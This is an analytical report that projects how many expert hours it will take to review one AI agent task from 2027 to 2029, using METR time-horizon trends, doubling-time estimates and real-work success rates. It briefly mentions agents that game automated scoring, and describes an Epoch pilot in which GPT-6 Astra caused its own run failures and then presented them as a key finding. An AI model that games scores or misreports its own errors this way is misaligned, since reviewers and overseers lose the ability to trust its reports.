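# Projecting how many expert hours it will take to review one AI task, 2027 to 2029

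## What is being projected and the formula behind it

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a command line and a web browser, that works through a job in many steps without a person directing each one. Suppose a company gives an agent the specification for a new billing module and access to its existing code. The job would take a skilled engineer about 40 hours. The agent hands back the code, a set of tests and a short account of what it built. Before the module goes into use, an expert has to read it, run it and decide whether to accept it. This report projects the number of hours such a review will take, from now to the end of 2029, as agents hand back larger pieces of work.

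AI can already do some jobs of this size. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a system that carries out well-defined research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people at the company still judge which results to pursue. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) lists longer software jobs with very precise specifications: a web browser, a C compiler and the port of a large game, all of which would take people many weeks or months.

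The length of task that the best agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. It is much less clear whether expert review time grows at the same pace, and there appears to be no established forecast of it. One can still make a conditional projection from a starting task length, a growth rate and a rule that links review time to task length. The projection is only as reliable as these inputs, some of which are little more than guesses.

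### Task length

Task length, T, is the number of hours a skilled person would need to do the task. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its test tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) includes tasks that take 3 seconds (picking the shell script out of four file names), 56 minutes (writing a Python script that converts data from one format to another) and 8 hours (speeding up a trading simulator with custom code for graphics chips).

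The agent's running time is separate from the task length. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and their speed varies with the computing provider and the software around the model. The reviewer's job stays the same, because the billing module contains the same code whether the agent took one hour or eight. If it took eight, a manager who budgets a quarter of the running time for review, instead of a quarter of the task length, will set aside 2 hours for a review that needs 10.

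Published figures on agent running time are easy to mistake for measures of task length. OpenAI's research organisation runs 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, but this figure counts running time in eight-hour days (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*). Ten agents working in parallel on ten small fixes would raise the figure without making any task longer.

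Task lengths also do not add up across separate jobs. METR treats 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each take one without needing to talk to each other. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before. Review plausibly works the same way, since many people can split the checking of 1,000 answers, but at least one reviewer has to understand the whole debugged system.

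At the task lengths projected for 2029, what counts as one task depends partly on how someone chose to divide the work. Cotra suspects that most software projects of many person-months are bundles of tasks that each last a few weeks, much as a school test of a hundred questions is a hundred very short tasks. She doubts that these tasks can be separated completely, and guesses that dividing a six-month project into parts that people could do without knowing the whole might itself take two months.

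T also depends on which skilled person does the task. METR's specialists start each task with little background, as a new hire would. On a small set of METR's own software fixes, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A company that compares review time with its own engineers' hours therefore has to use those engineers' hours for T as well.

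### Time horizon and doubling time

An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR measures it by running the agent on tasks of many lengths, fitting a curve that relates the chance of success to task length, and finding the length where the curve crosses the chosen rate. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

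A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of around that length METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks shorter than the horizon are not necessarily safe to delegate, because some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time (METR, 2026).

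The doubling time, D, is the number of months in which the horizon of the best models doubles. If people delegate tasks as long as the horizon, the task length t months after the start is

T(t) = T0 × 2^(t/D)

where T0 is the horizon at the start. Take 40 hours in December 2026. With a doubling time of 4 months, the task length is 80 hours in April 2027 and 160 hours in August. With 7 months, it gets to 80 hours in July.

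The equation assumes that D stays constant, a pattern in past results that may not continue. Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always raise difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. So a growth rate that held over one range of task lengths may not hold over the next.

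### From task length to review hours

Review hours, R, are the expert hours spent judging one finished attempt. They include reading the work, running it and reaching a verdict, but not repairing it. The horizon data contain no information about review hours because METR's original tasks have success criteria that a program can check. METR wrote that finding out how much human time agents save would require measuring how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking output and writing code by hand, using sources such as screen recordings.

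So the link to review has to come from elsewhere. The review ratio, r, is review hours divided by task length. Anyone who measures it does so on tasks of some particular length, which is the anchor length, A. To carry the ratio over to other lengths takes one more number, the scaling exponent b, which is the power to which review hours grow with task length:

R(T) = r × A × (T/A)^b

Suppose review takes a quarter of the task length on 7-hour tasks, so r is 0.25 and A is 7. Reviewing one then takes 0.25 × 7 = 1.75 hours. The billing module, at 40 hours, is 5.71 times as long. If b is 1, its review also takes 5.71 times as long, and 1.75 × 5.71 comes to 10 hours. This is a quarter of 40, because the anchor cancels out when b is 1.

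For any other b, the result depends on the anchor. At b = 0.5 the same module needs 4.2 hours of review, about a tenth of the task length instead of a quarter. At b = 1.2 it needs 14.2 hours. An exponent below 1 would be plausible if the expert could rely on tests and read only the riskiest parts closely. If large systems failed mostly where their parts interact, b could be above 1, because the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of parts. METR expects a similar effect in human help during the work, where an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways and each intervention will take more labour. This is weak evidence about b because it concerns help during the work more than review.

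The exponent also determines how much it matters whether tasks are counted correctly. For the 1,000 one-hour problems, the formula at b = 1 gives 250 hours of review whether they are counted as 1,000 tasks or, wrongly, as a single 1,000-hour task. At b = 0.5, it gives 661 hours with the correct count and 21 hours with the wrong one.

Substituting the first equation into the second shows that review hours double every D/b months. When b = 1, they double as often as the horizon does. If b is 0.5 and the horizon doubles every 4 months, review hours double every 8 months.

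### Three figures that all sound like "hours per task"

Hours per task reviewed is R itself, which is 10 hours for the billing module. This is the figure to use when asking whether one person can do the review. Ten hours is a day or two of an expert's time. A review of 500 hours would take one expert about three months, so a company would probably have to split it among several people, none of whom would see all of the work.

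Staffing depends on review hours per task produced, averaged over all the tasks the agents finish, including those no expert reviews. This average is s × R, where s, the sampled share, is the fraction of finished tasks that an expert reviews. Say a company's agents finish 30 week-long tasks every week. Reviewing them all takes 300 hours, or ten experts who each review for 30 hours a week. Reviewing one in five takes 60 hours, or two experts, though each review still takes ten hours. METR selects runs to review in its own testing. Out of about 1,000 runs per model, software and staff flag those where the agent may have gamed the scoring, and several people check the flagged runs.

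The cost of usable work depends on hours per accepted task. If an expert reviews every attempt, this figure is R/p, where p is the success rate, the share of attempts that a competent reviewer should accept. The formula assumes that the expert judges correctly and that a bad attempt takes as long to judge as a good one. At a success rate of one half, the company pays for two 10-hour reviews, on average, to get one module it can use, for a total of 20 hours. At one quarter, the total is 40 hours, as long as an engineer would have spent writing the module. When b is 1, review takes as long as writing once p falls to r.

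The success rate p that an expert reviewer sees is probably below one half for tasks at the agent's 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours should succeed on half of all 40-hour tasks, but that success is measured by an automatic score. METR found that agents do substantially worse when the scoring is holistic, which is closer to what an expert reviewer does.

### Measurements, assumptions and choices

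The worked case is a set of illustrative inputs for the two equations.

| Input | Worked case | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in December 2026 (T0) | 40 hours | Measurement, on test tasks |
| Doubling time (D) | 4 or 7 months | Measurement up to 2026, assumption from then on |
| Review ratio (r) | 0.25 | Illustrative value for something one can measure |
| Anchor length (A) | 7 hours | Comes with the review ratio |
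| Scaling exponent (b) | 1 | Assumption |
| Sampled share (s) | 1 (every task) | Policy choice |
| Success rate (p) | Left open | Measurement on test tasks, estimate for real work |

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, carried the uncertainty in the human completion times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between one person and another, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With b at 1, review time would shift by the same factor, so the 10 hours for a task at today's horizon could be anything from about 4 to 23. Such an error is a realistic possibility because human times in METR's newest set of tasks are mostly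 estimates, as Faisal notes.

The formula uses b = 1 for simplicity. This choice has little effect on projections near the 7-hour anchor but a large effect far from it, and by 2029 the projected tasks are very far from 7 hours.

A company chooses the sampled share by weighing the cost of review against the harm an unreviewed mistake could do. It also has some control over task length, because it doesn't have to delegate tasks as long as the horizon allows. If it keeps assigning 40-hour tasks while agents become capable of much longer ones, the formula gives 10 hours of review per task in 2029, the same as today.

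## Choosing the starting horizon and the doubling time

The projection's starting horizon and doubling time come mainly from METR's measurements. These are much more reliable for tasks that take minutes or hours than for the week-long tasks where the worked case begins.

### How METR gets from timed tasks to a trend

About four people typically attempt each of METR's tasks. METR averages the successful times with a geometric mean, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If four people succeed in 2, 3, 4 and 12 hours, the ordinary average is 5.25 hours and the geometric mean is 4.1 hours. Fithian notes that 29% of the tasks had no usable timings, for example because too few people succeeded, and METR used an expert's value instead.

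An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(T)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length T. The number α rises with the agent's ability, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). With T in minutes and the invented values α = 5 and β = 0.6, the horizon is about 320 minutes.

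The last step is to plot the base-2 logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. The slope is the number of doublings per month, and one divided by the slope is the doubling time. In METR's January 2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes. That is 6.5 doublings in 32 months, or one every 5 months. METR's line is also fitted to the models released between them and is a little steeper, with a doubling every 4.3 months.

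This procedure does not force the growth to be exponential. As Fithian points out, it estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the straight line is a pattern in the results.

### The published doubling times

In January 2026 METR enlarged its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The doubling time depends on the task suite and even more on the starting year.

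| Models released | Original suite | January 2026 suite | Growth per year on the newer suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The 131-day figure has a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the 196-day figure in the top row is based partly on their earlier horizons.

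The doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days without any model getting better. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The change in testing software mattered less. When METR ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and the new software, the horizons were almost the same.

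Rates for short recent periods are especially unstable. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Five months later, with newer models and more long tasks, METR estimated 89 days for the whole period since 2024. The rate since 2023 has been more stable. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) used METR's data as of October 2026 and got 129 days.

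METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present evidence from METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and add in the second half of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The figures being quoted come from press reports. Faisal, citing The Information, gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months and says that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks about a work week long. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which retells an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update added some tasks far longer than those in the original suite and some that are more open-ended.

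The new doubling time of about 110 days is slightly shorter than the four months both press reports give for the older chart, but the two figures are only loosely comparable. METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was about seven months, and four months is close to the later estimate for models since 2023. The new figure is between METR's January estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. The shorter doubling time could reflect faster progress, different tasks or a different starting year.

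### How weak the evidence is for long tasks

The January suite had 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of them, so the other 26 lengths are estimates. An agent with a horizon of several days succeeds at nearly all the short tasks, so its measured horizon depends almost entirely on the long ones.

Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours and an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, gave more weight to a simple count of solved tasks than to the 12-hour estimate, which she did not take literally. Of 19 software tasks with estimated lengths above 8 hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and 4 reliably.

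By May 2026, METR was warning on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The next month, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, and a small amount of evidence shared by Anthropic supported that judgment. It also thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research and development on frontier projects lasting several weeks.

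The November suite was meant to help with this, but timing people is again a problem with longer tasks. Paying four experts to spend a week each on one task is expensive for a single data point, and some of them will fail. Faisal's "about a work week" should therefore be read as a round figure.

### What the two re-analyses change

In ErnestScribbler's re-analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times barely changed the doubling time but widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that many people fail is harder than it looks from the successful completion times alone.

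The doubling time is less sensitive to errors in the human times because it is fitted to the logarithm of the horizon. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon changes by that factor, and the line shifts without changing its slope. An error of a factor of 2.3, the size ErnestScribbler considered, equals 1.2 doublings. It moves every projected date earlier or later by about 5 months if the doubling time is 4 months, and by more than 8 months if the doubling time is 7 months.

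An error that grows with task length would change the estimated doubling time. This could happen if, as ErnestScribbler suggests, METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, though we can't test this with the available data. Their times would then understate how long a typical expert needs, and the newest horizons would be too short. If the understatement grew from nothing at GPT-4's horizon to a factor of two at Opus 4.5's, there would be 7.5 doublings between them instead of 6.5, and the doubling time would fall from 5 months to 4.3.

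Fithian replaced METR's straight line between log task length and difficulty with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data, and found that equal multiples of task length are not equally hard. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. On held-out tasks, it predicted success better than the straight line on all 12 of Fithian's measures, although most of the gain came from GPT-4-era models, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two approaches give almost the same curve.

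This weakens the argument for extending the trend line, though not the recent horizon estimates themselves. The current data cover tasks of up to about 30 hours, and the whole projection to 2029 lies beyond that. Fithian sees no reason to assume that difficulty will keep the same relation to time for longer tasks, and the curve could turn flat or steep again. If it flattens, a modest gain in ability would extend the horizon from one week to several, but if it steepens, years of steady progress might add only a few days.

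### Whether the trend will hold

The main reason to expect the exponential trend to continue is that it has held so far. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential trend fitted much better than a linear one or a hyperbolic one, in which the growth rate keeps rising. METR decided against an S-shaped trend because it saw no sign of slowing, and because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling almost anywhere. This is a good reason not to fit a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that there is none. Faisal reports that the exponential trend was still unbroken in November 2026.

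People who expect acceleration point out that AI now does part of the work of improving AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. They now put the chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. That work includes reviewing what an agent produces, so if AI reached that point by then, it could do the review, and people could choose how many expert hours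 to spend on each task.

Their forecast relies more on METR's assessment than on any other source, and outsiders can check little of that assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The measured speed-up is in general capability, which may not translate one for one into horizons. Doubling the pace would cut a 4-month doubling time to 2 months, but the reported doubling time is 3.6 months.

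Horizons could also start to grow faster if, as Cotra suspects, long projects are bundles of shorter tasks. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage a large project while others did the pieces, and the project's length would hardly matter. She thinks this probably won't fully work. A colleague of hers has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, so that a big but easily divided project wouldn't count as a very long task.

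Even mild acceleration changes the result a lot. Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before. By December 2029 there would be almost 22 doublings, instead of the 9 that a constant doubling time gives, and in April 2030 the formula would give an infinite horizon. No one has measured the rate of acceleration for horizons, and the projection is so sensitive to it that it is of little use for planning.

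One argument for a slowdown is that the recent speed-up may not extend to work that programs can't easily check, which is the work that most needs an expert reviewer. Epoch AI, a research group, gives this warning after finding faster progress on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in these fields, so companies can use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that succeed. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, did not accelerate in the same way, though there was too little earlier data to make a change easy to detect. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

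Computing power is also a limit. Companies could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it used a small part of the computing for training. Once it uses a large part, it can grow only about as fast as total training computing, and the doubling time could drift back towards its older value. New training methods might prevent this, as they have before.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons are already growing much more slowly in real work. Naam finds that from June to October 2026, models' horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's internal research tasks grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart. The internal horizon is also far shorter. If it were shorter by a constant factor, only the starting value would change, but a growing factor would mean a longer doubling time for the work that companies actually delegate. The comparison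 covers only four months, about one doubling at METR's recent pace, which is very little data for estimating a rate. But it is one of the few direct measurements outside a benchmark, and a reason to keep a slow case in the projection.

### Why the worked case uses 4 and 7 months

A doubling time of four months, or about 122 days, represents the recent trend continuing unchanged. It is within METR's interval for models since 2023, and close to both the 131 days METR found and the 129 days in the paper by Malo and colleagues.

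The slow case uses a doubling time of seven months, which is a return to the long-run rate. METR describes its measured 196 days as seven months, but 196 days is nearer to six and a half, so the slow case is slightly slower than the measured trend. Seven months is also well outside METR's interval for models since 2023, so using it assumes that the recent pace will not last, for reasons such as those Epoch AI and Naam give.

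The reported doubling time of 3.6 months serves as a faster check. It is only a tenth shorter than 4 months, but over the three years to December 2029 it produces ten doublings instead of nine, so the final horizon is twice as long. The 89-day doubling time is shorter still, but it is a poor basis for a three-year projection because it covers so few models and changed so much when METR replaced its tasks.

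Doubling times of 4 and 7 months describe different futures, and the evidence does not show how probable each one is. Presenting their average, 5.5 months, as the most likely doubling time would therefore be a mistake. A scenario in which the doubling time changes partway through is easier to interpret. If it stayed at 4 months through 2027 and then rose to 7, the horizon in December 2029 would be about 3,400 hours.

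The 40-hour starting horizon is a literal reading of "about a work week", treated as a 50% horizon. METR's older data provide a check that doesn't depend on the press. Opus 4.5's horizon was 5.3 hours in November 2025, and doubling every 131 days brings it to 39 hours by early December 2026. A doubling time of 196 days gives 20 hours, and one of 89 days gives 100. With the 131-day doubling time, the two ends of the interval for Opus 4.5's horizon give 21 and 89 hours.

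Forecasts made during the year fall on both sides of 40 hours. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was 40. After Opus 4.6 came out, she called her median much too low and guessed over 100 hours for the kind of software tasks in METR's suite. Starting from 100 hours instead of 40 would make every date earlier by about 5 months if the horizon doubles every 4 months, and by about 9 months if it doubles every 7.

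From 40 hours in December 2026, the horizon would reach a work month of 167 hours and a work year of 2,000 hours at these dates:

| Doubling time | Work month | Work year | Horizon in December 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | July 2027 | August 2028 | 40,960 hours |
| 4 months | August 2027 | October 2028 | 20,480 hours |
| 7 months | February 2028 | March 2030 | 1,413 hours |

If the trend continues with a doubling time of 4 months, the final projected horizon is about ten years of one person's work, which is hundreds of times longer than any task in METR's January suite. There are probably few single tasks that long.

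### Putting a band around the trend

Resampling the models shows how much the doubling time depends on which ones happen to be in the data. The steps are:

1. List the leading models with their release dates and horizons.
2. Draw the same number of models at random from the list, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Fit the line to this draw, and record its doubling time and the horizon it predicts for December 2026.
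4. Repeat several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

One can do a cruder version in a spreadsheet by leaving out one model at a time. The six models below are from METR's January data, and each had the longest horizon on METR's published comparison list when the model was released. Fitting a line to all six gives a doubling time of 4.5 months and a horizon of 35 hours in December 2026.

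| Model left out | Release | Its horizon | Doubling time without it | December 2026 horizon without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 3.7 months | 64 hours |
| GPT-4 (later version) | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 5.0 months | 28 hours |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 4.5 months | 38 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 4.5 months | 32 hours |
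| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 4.6 months | 31 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 4.5 months | 33 hours |

The two oldest models have by far the most influence, because they are alone at one end of the line. Dropping any of the recent ones barely changes the doubling time. Applying the jackknife, the standard formula for leave-one-out estimates, to the six slopes gives a rough 95% band of 3.2 to 7.8 months, which is wide, as expected with only six models.

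The doubling time and the starting horizon are also correlated in the table, where the steepest line ends at the highest horizon. A projection that takes both from the fitted line should therefore keep each pair together. Sampling them separately would often match a steep slope with a low start and make the final band too narrow. With the start fixed at 40 hours, only the doubling time varies.

METR calculates its own interval with a different kind of resampling, redrawing task families, tasks and runs. The interval therefore shows how much the result depends on the choice of tasks. Redrawing only the runs would show much less, because repeated attempts at the same task usually end the same way. Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

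Over three years, compounding turns METR's fairly narrow doubling-time interval of 107 to 161 days into a wide range of horizons. Starting from 40 hours in December 2026, the horizon would reach between about 4,500 and 48,000 hours in December 2029.

Neither kind of resampling accounts for an error shared by all the human times, such as the factor of 2.3, or for models missing from the list. METR warns that its published results are not a complete record of the most capable models. The models are also not independent. They attempted the same tasks, and a few companies built them with similar methods, so one unusual group of tasks can shift several horizons at once. Most importantly, resampling uses only past results. The doubling time could fall outside the band if reinforcement learning runs short of computing power in 2027, or if AI begins to speed up its own development much more. The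 7-month case allows for the first possibility, but the 3.6-month check allows for the second only slightly.

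## Adjusting the horizon to the work people actually delegate

Even if the best agents have a horizon of 40 hours, few of the tasks that reach a reviewer will be that long. Reviewers see the tasks people choose to delegate, and most of those are probably much shorter.

### How test tasks differ from delegated ones

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified so that a program can score them. It points out that most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with existing code. For example, an agent that builds a billing module may go wrong because one large customer has a special contract that the specification omits.

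The people METR timed also lacked this background, so their times probably overstate how long an expert who does equivalent work every day would need. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the same gap applies here, a task that takes a newcomer 40 hours would take the company's own engineer about 2 to 8 hours.

The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but with different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

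People who can't accept half the attempts failing will give agents shorter tasks. The 40-hour horizon at 50% success shrinks to about 8 hours at 80% success. Much work also comes in small pieces, such as a failing test or a chart for a report, and better agents don't make those pieces any longer. People may respond to better agents by running more of them at once. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers average daily peaks of at least four agents running at once, according to *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026).

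Delegated tasks are nevertheless getting longer. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks more often. But these tasks won't necessarily grow as fast as the horizon.

### How often agents succeed on tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

In November 2026 OpenAI published estimates of how often agents finish delegated research tasks without a person stepping in. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the rates for two bands of task length:

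| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The task lengths are estimates, since nobody timed a person doing the same work. OpenAI described an earlier version of the method in September. An AI classifier reads the sessions, estimates how long a person would have needed and looks for evidence of how the task turned out. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. These often need an expert's judgment most, so leaving them out could make the reported success rate higher than the one a reviewer would find. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison.

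A task can still succeed when an agent needs human help to finish it. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, so the total success rate was more than twice the unassisted one. Review hours as defined here exclude the time people spend on these interventions, so a company has to budget for it separately.

Fitting METR's logistic curve to the two success rates, with each band placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives a rough 50% horizon of 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every 5 months, which is between the two cases used in this projection, but both horizons are far below 40 hours. The fit can't be checked because each curve has only two points.

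Success also varies a great deal by kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unassisted on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model for its users). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) converts the 25% into a 75% failure rate, which is too high if some of those tasks succeeded after a person helped.

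This variation matters because people change what they delegate, which is why OpenAI warns that its figures don't isolate changes in capability. Suppose researchers delegated only these two kinds of work. If monitoring made up a fifth of the tasks, the overall success rate would be 36%. If it grew to half, the rate would be 52% with the same agents. Something like this may have happened, since monitoring was one of the categories that grew notably between January and August. The bias could also go the other way if people who trust agents more give them harder problems of the same length. The success rate would then understate the improvement.

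### Work judged by an employer's standard

OpenAI's figures still depend on a classifier to label which tasks succeeded. Epoch AI tested models more directly by giving them its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November met the standard Epoch sets for employees. The six included the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

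The October round used 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch scored the output against a rubric, a list of what it would expect from a human employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that every one of those tasks would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

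A score of 65% doesn't mean 65% of the work is done, because the models may be meeting the easier items. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, and a reviewer who read only the write-up could easily have believed that finding.

Epoch dropped one task from the test because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch partly automates that step. This complicates any measurement of what reviewers receive, because experts may stop checking short tasks as agents become reliable on them. That would raise the average length of the tasks they do check, even if nobody delegates anything longer.

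Acceptance rates are lower still in some other fields. In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare AI work on real freelance projects, in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis, with a paid professional's. The best model matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% when the index began, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (Center for AI Safety). Agents are also weak at open-ended research. For *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (AI as Normal Technology), researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers and thousands of dollars in API credits. They argue that success on easily checked tasks is weak evidence of ability in such research, where it is often unclear whether an approach is working and researchers have to backtrack.

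These tests measure the share of rubric items met or projects accepted, not the success rate at a given task length, so none of them gives a horizon. They suggest, however, that an expert reviewer will reject a lot of work that agents can technically complete.

### Is the benchmark horizon 33 times too long?

Naam quantifies the gap between benchmarks and real work by comparing the internal horizons at OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index and converted to METR's scale. At 80% success, the estimates for matching models are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best models on 1 September, the same conversion gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. That implies internal horizons of 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

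The two-band calculation gives a similar result for OpenAI, with an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. This supports Naam's claim that the internal horizon at 80% is short and slow to grow. But the calculation extrapolates from tasks of 2 to 8 hours to tasks of a few minutes, so small errors in the success rates can change the horizon a lot. If success in the longer band had been 32% in October instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes rather than 16.

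One of the three objections Naam takes up is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure. This matters for the largest ratios, because 26.7 hours is several times what METR's own trend suggests. Without the index, the worked case implies a 50% horizon of about 28 hours in October, if the doubling time is 4 months, and an 80% horizon of a fifth of that, or 5.7 hours. The 80% horizon is then 21 times the 16 minutes calculated from OpenAI's bands, so the gap is smaller but still large.

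Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, but the public models give no sign of a lead large enough to matter here. Mantell and Stewart reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score on the Epoch index in October. Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company has not published any in comparable detail, and he urges it to do so. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August doesn't settle the question, because it is a share of all the work, whereas OpenAI measured success on the tasks people chose to delegate.

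The third objection is stronger. People sometimes delegate tasks that are impossible, perhaps because the data don't exist or the idea is wrong, whereas most of METR's tasks have been completed by at least one person. If 15% of the tasks in both of OpenAI's bands were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would be 33 minutes instead of 16. If 30% were impossible, it would be 78 minutes, and a ratio of 33 would fall to about 7. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which share is right. The share matters less to a reviewer, because the agent will usually return something even when the task is impossible, and someone has to work out what went wrong.

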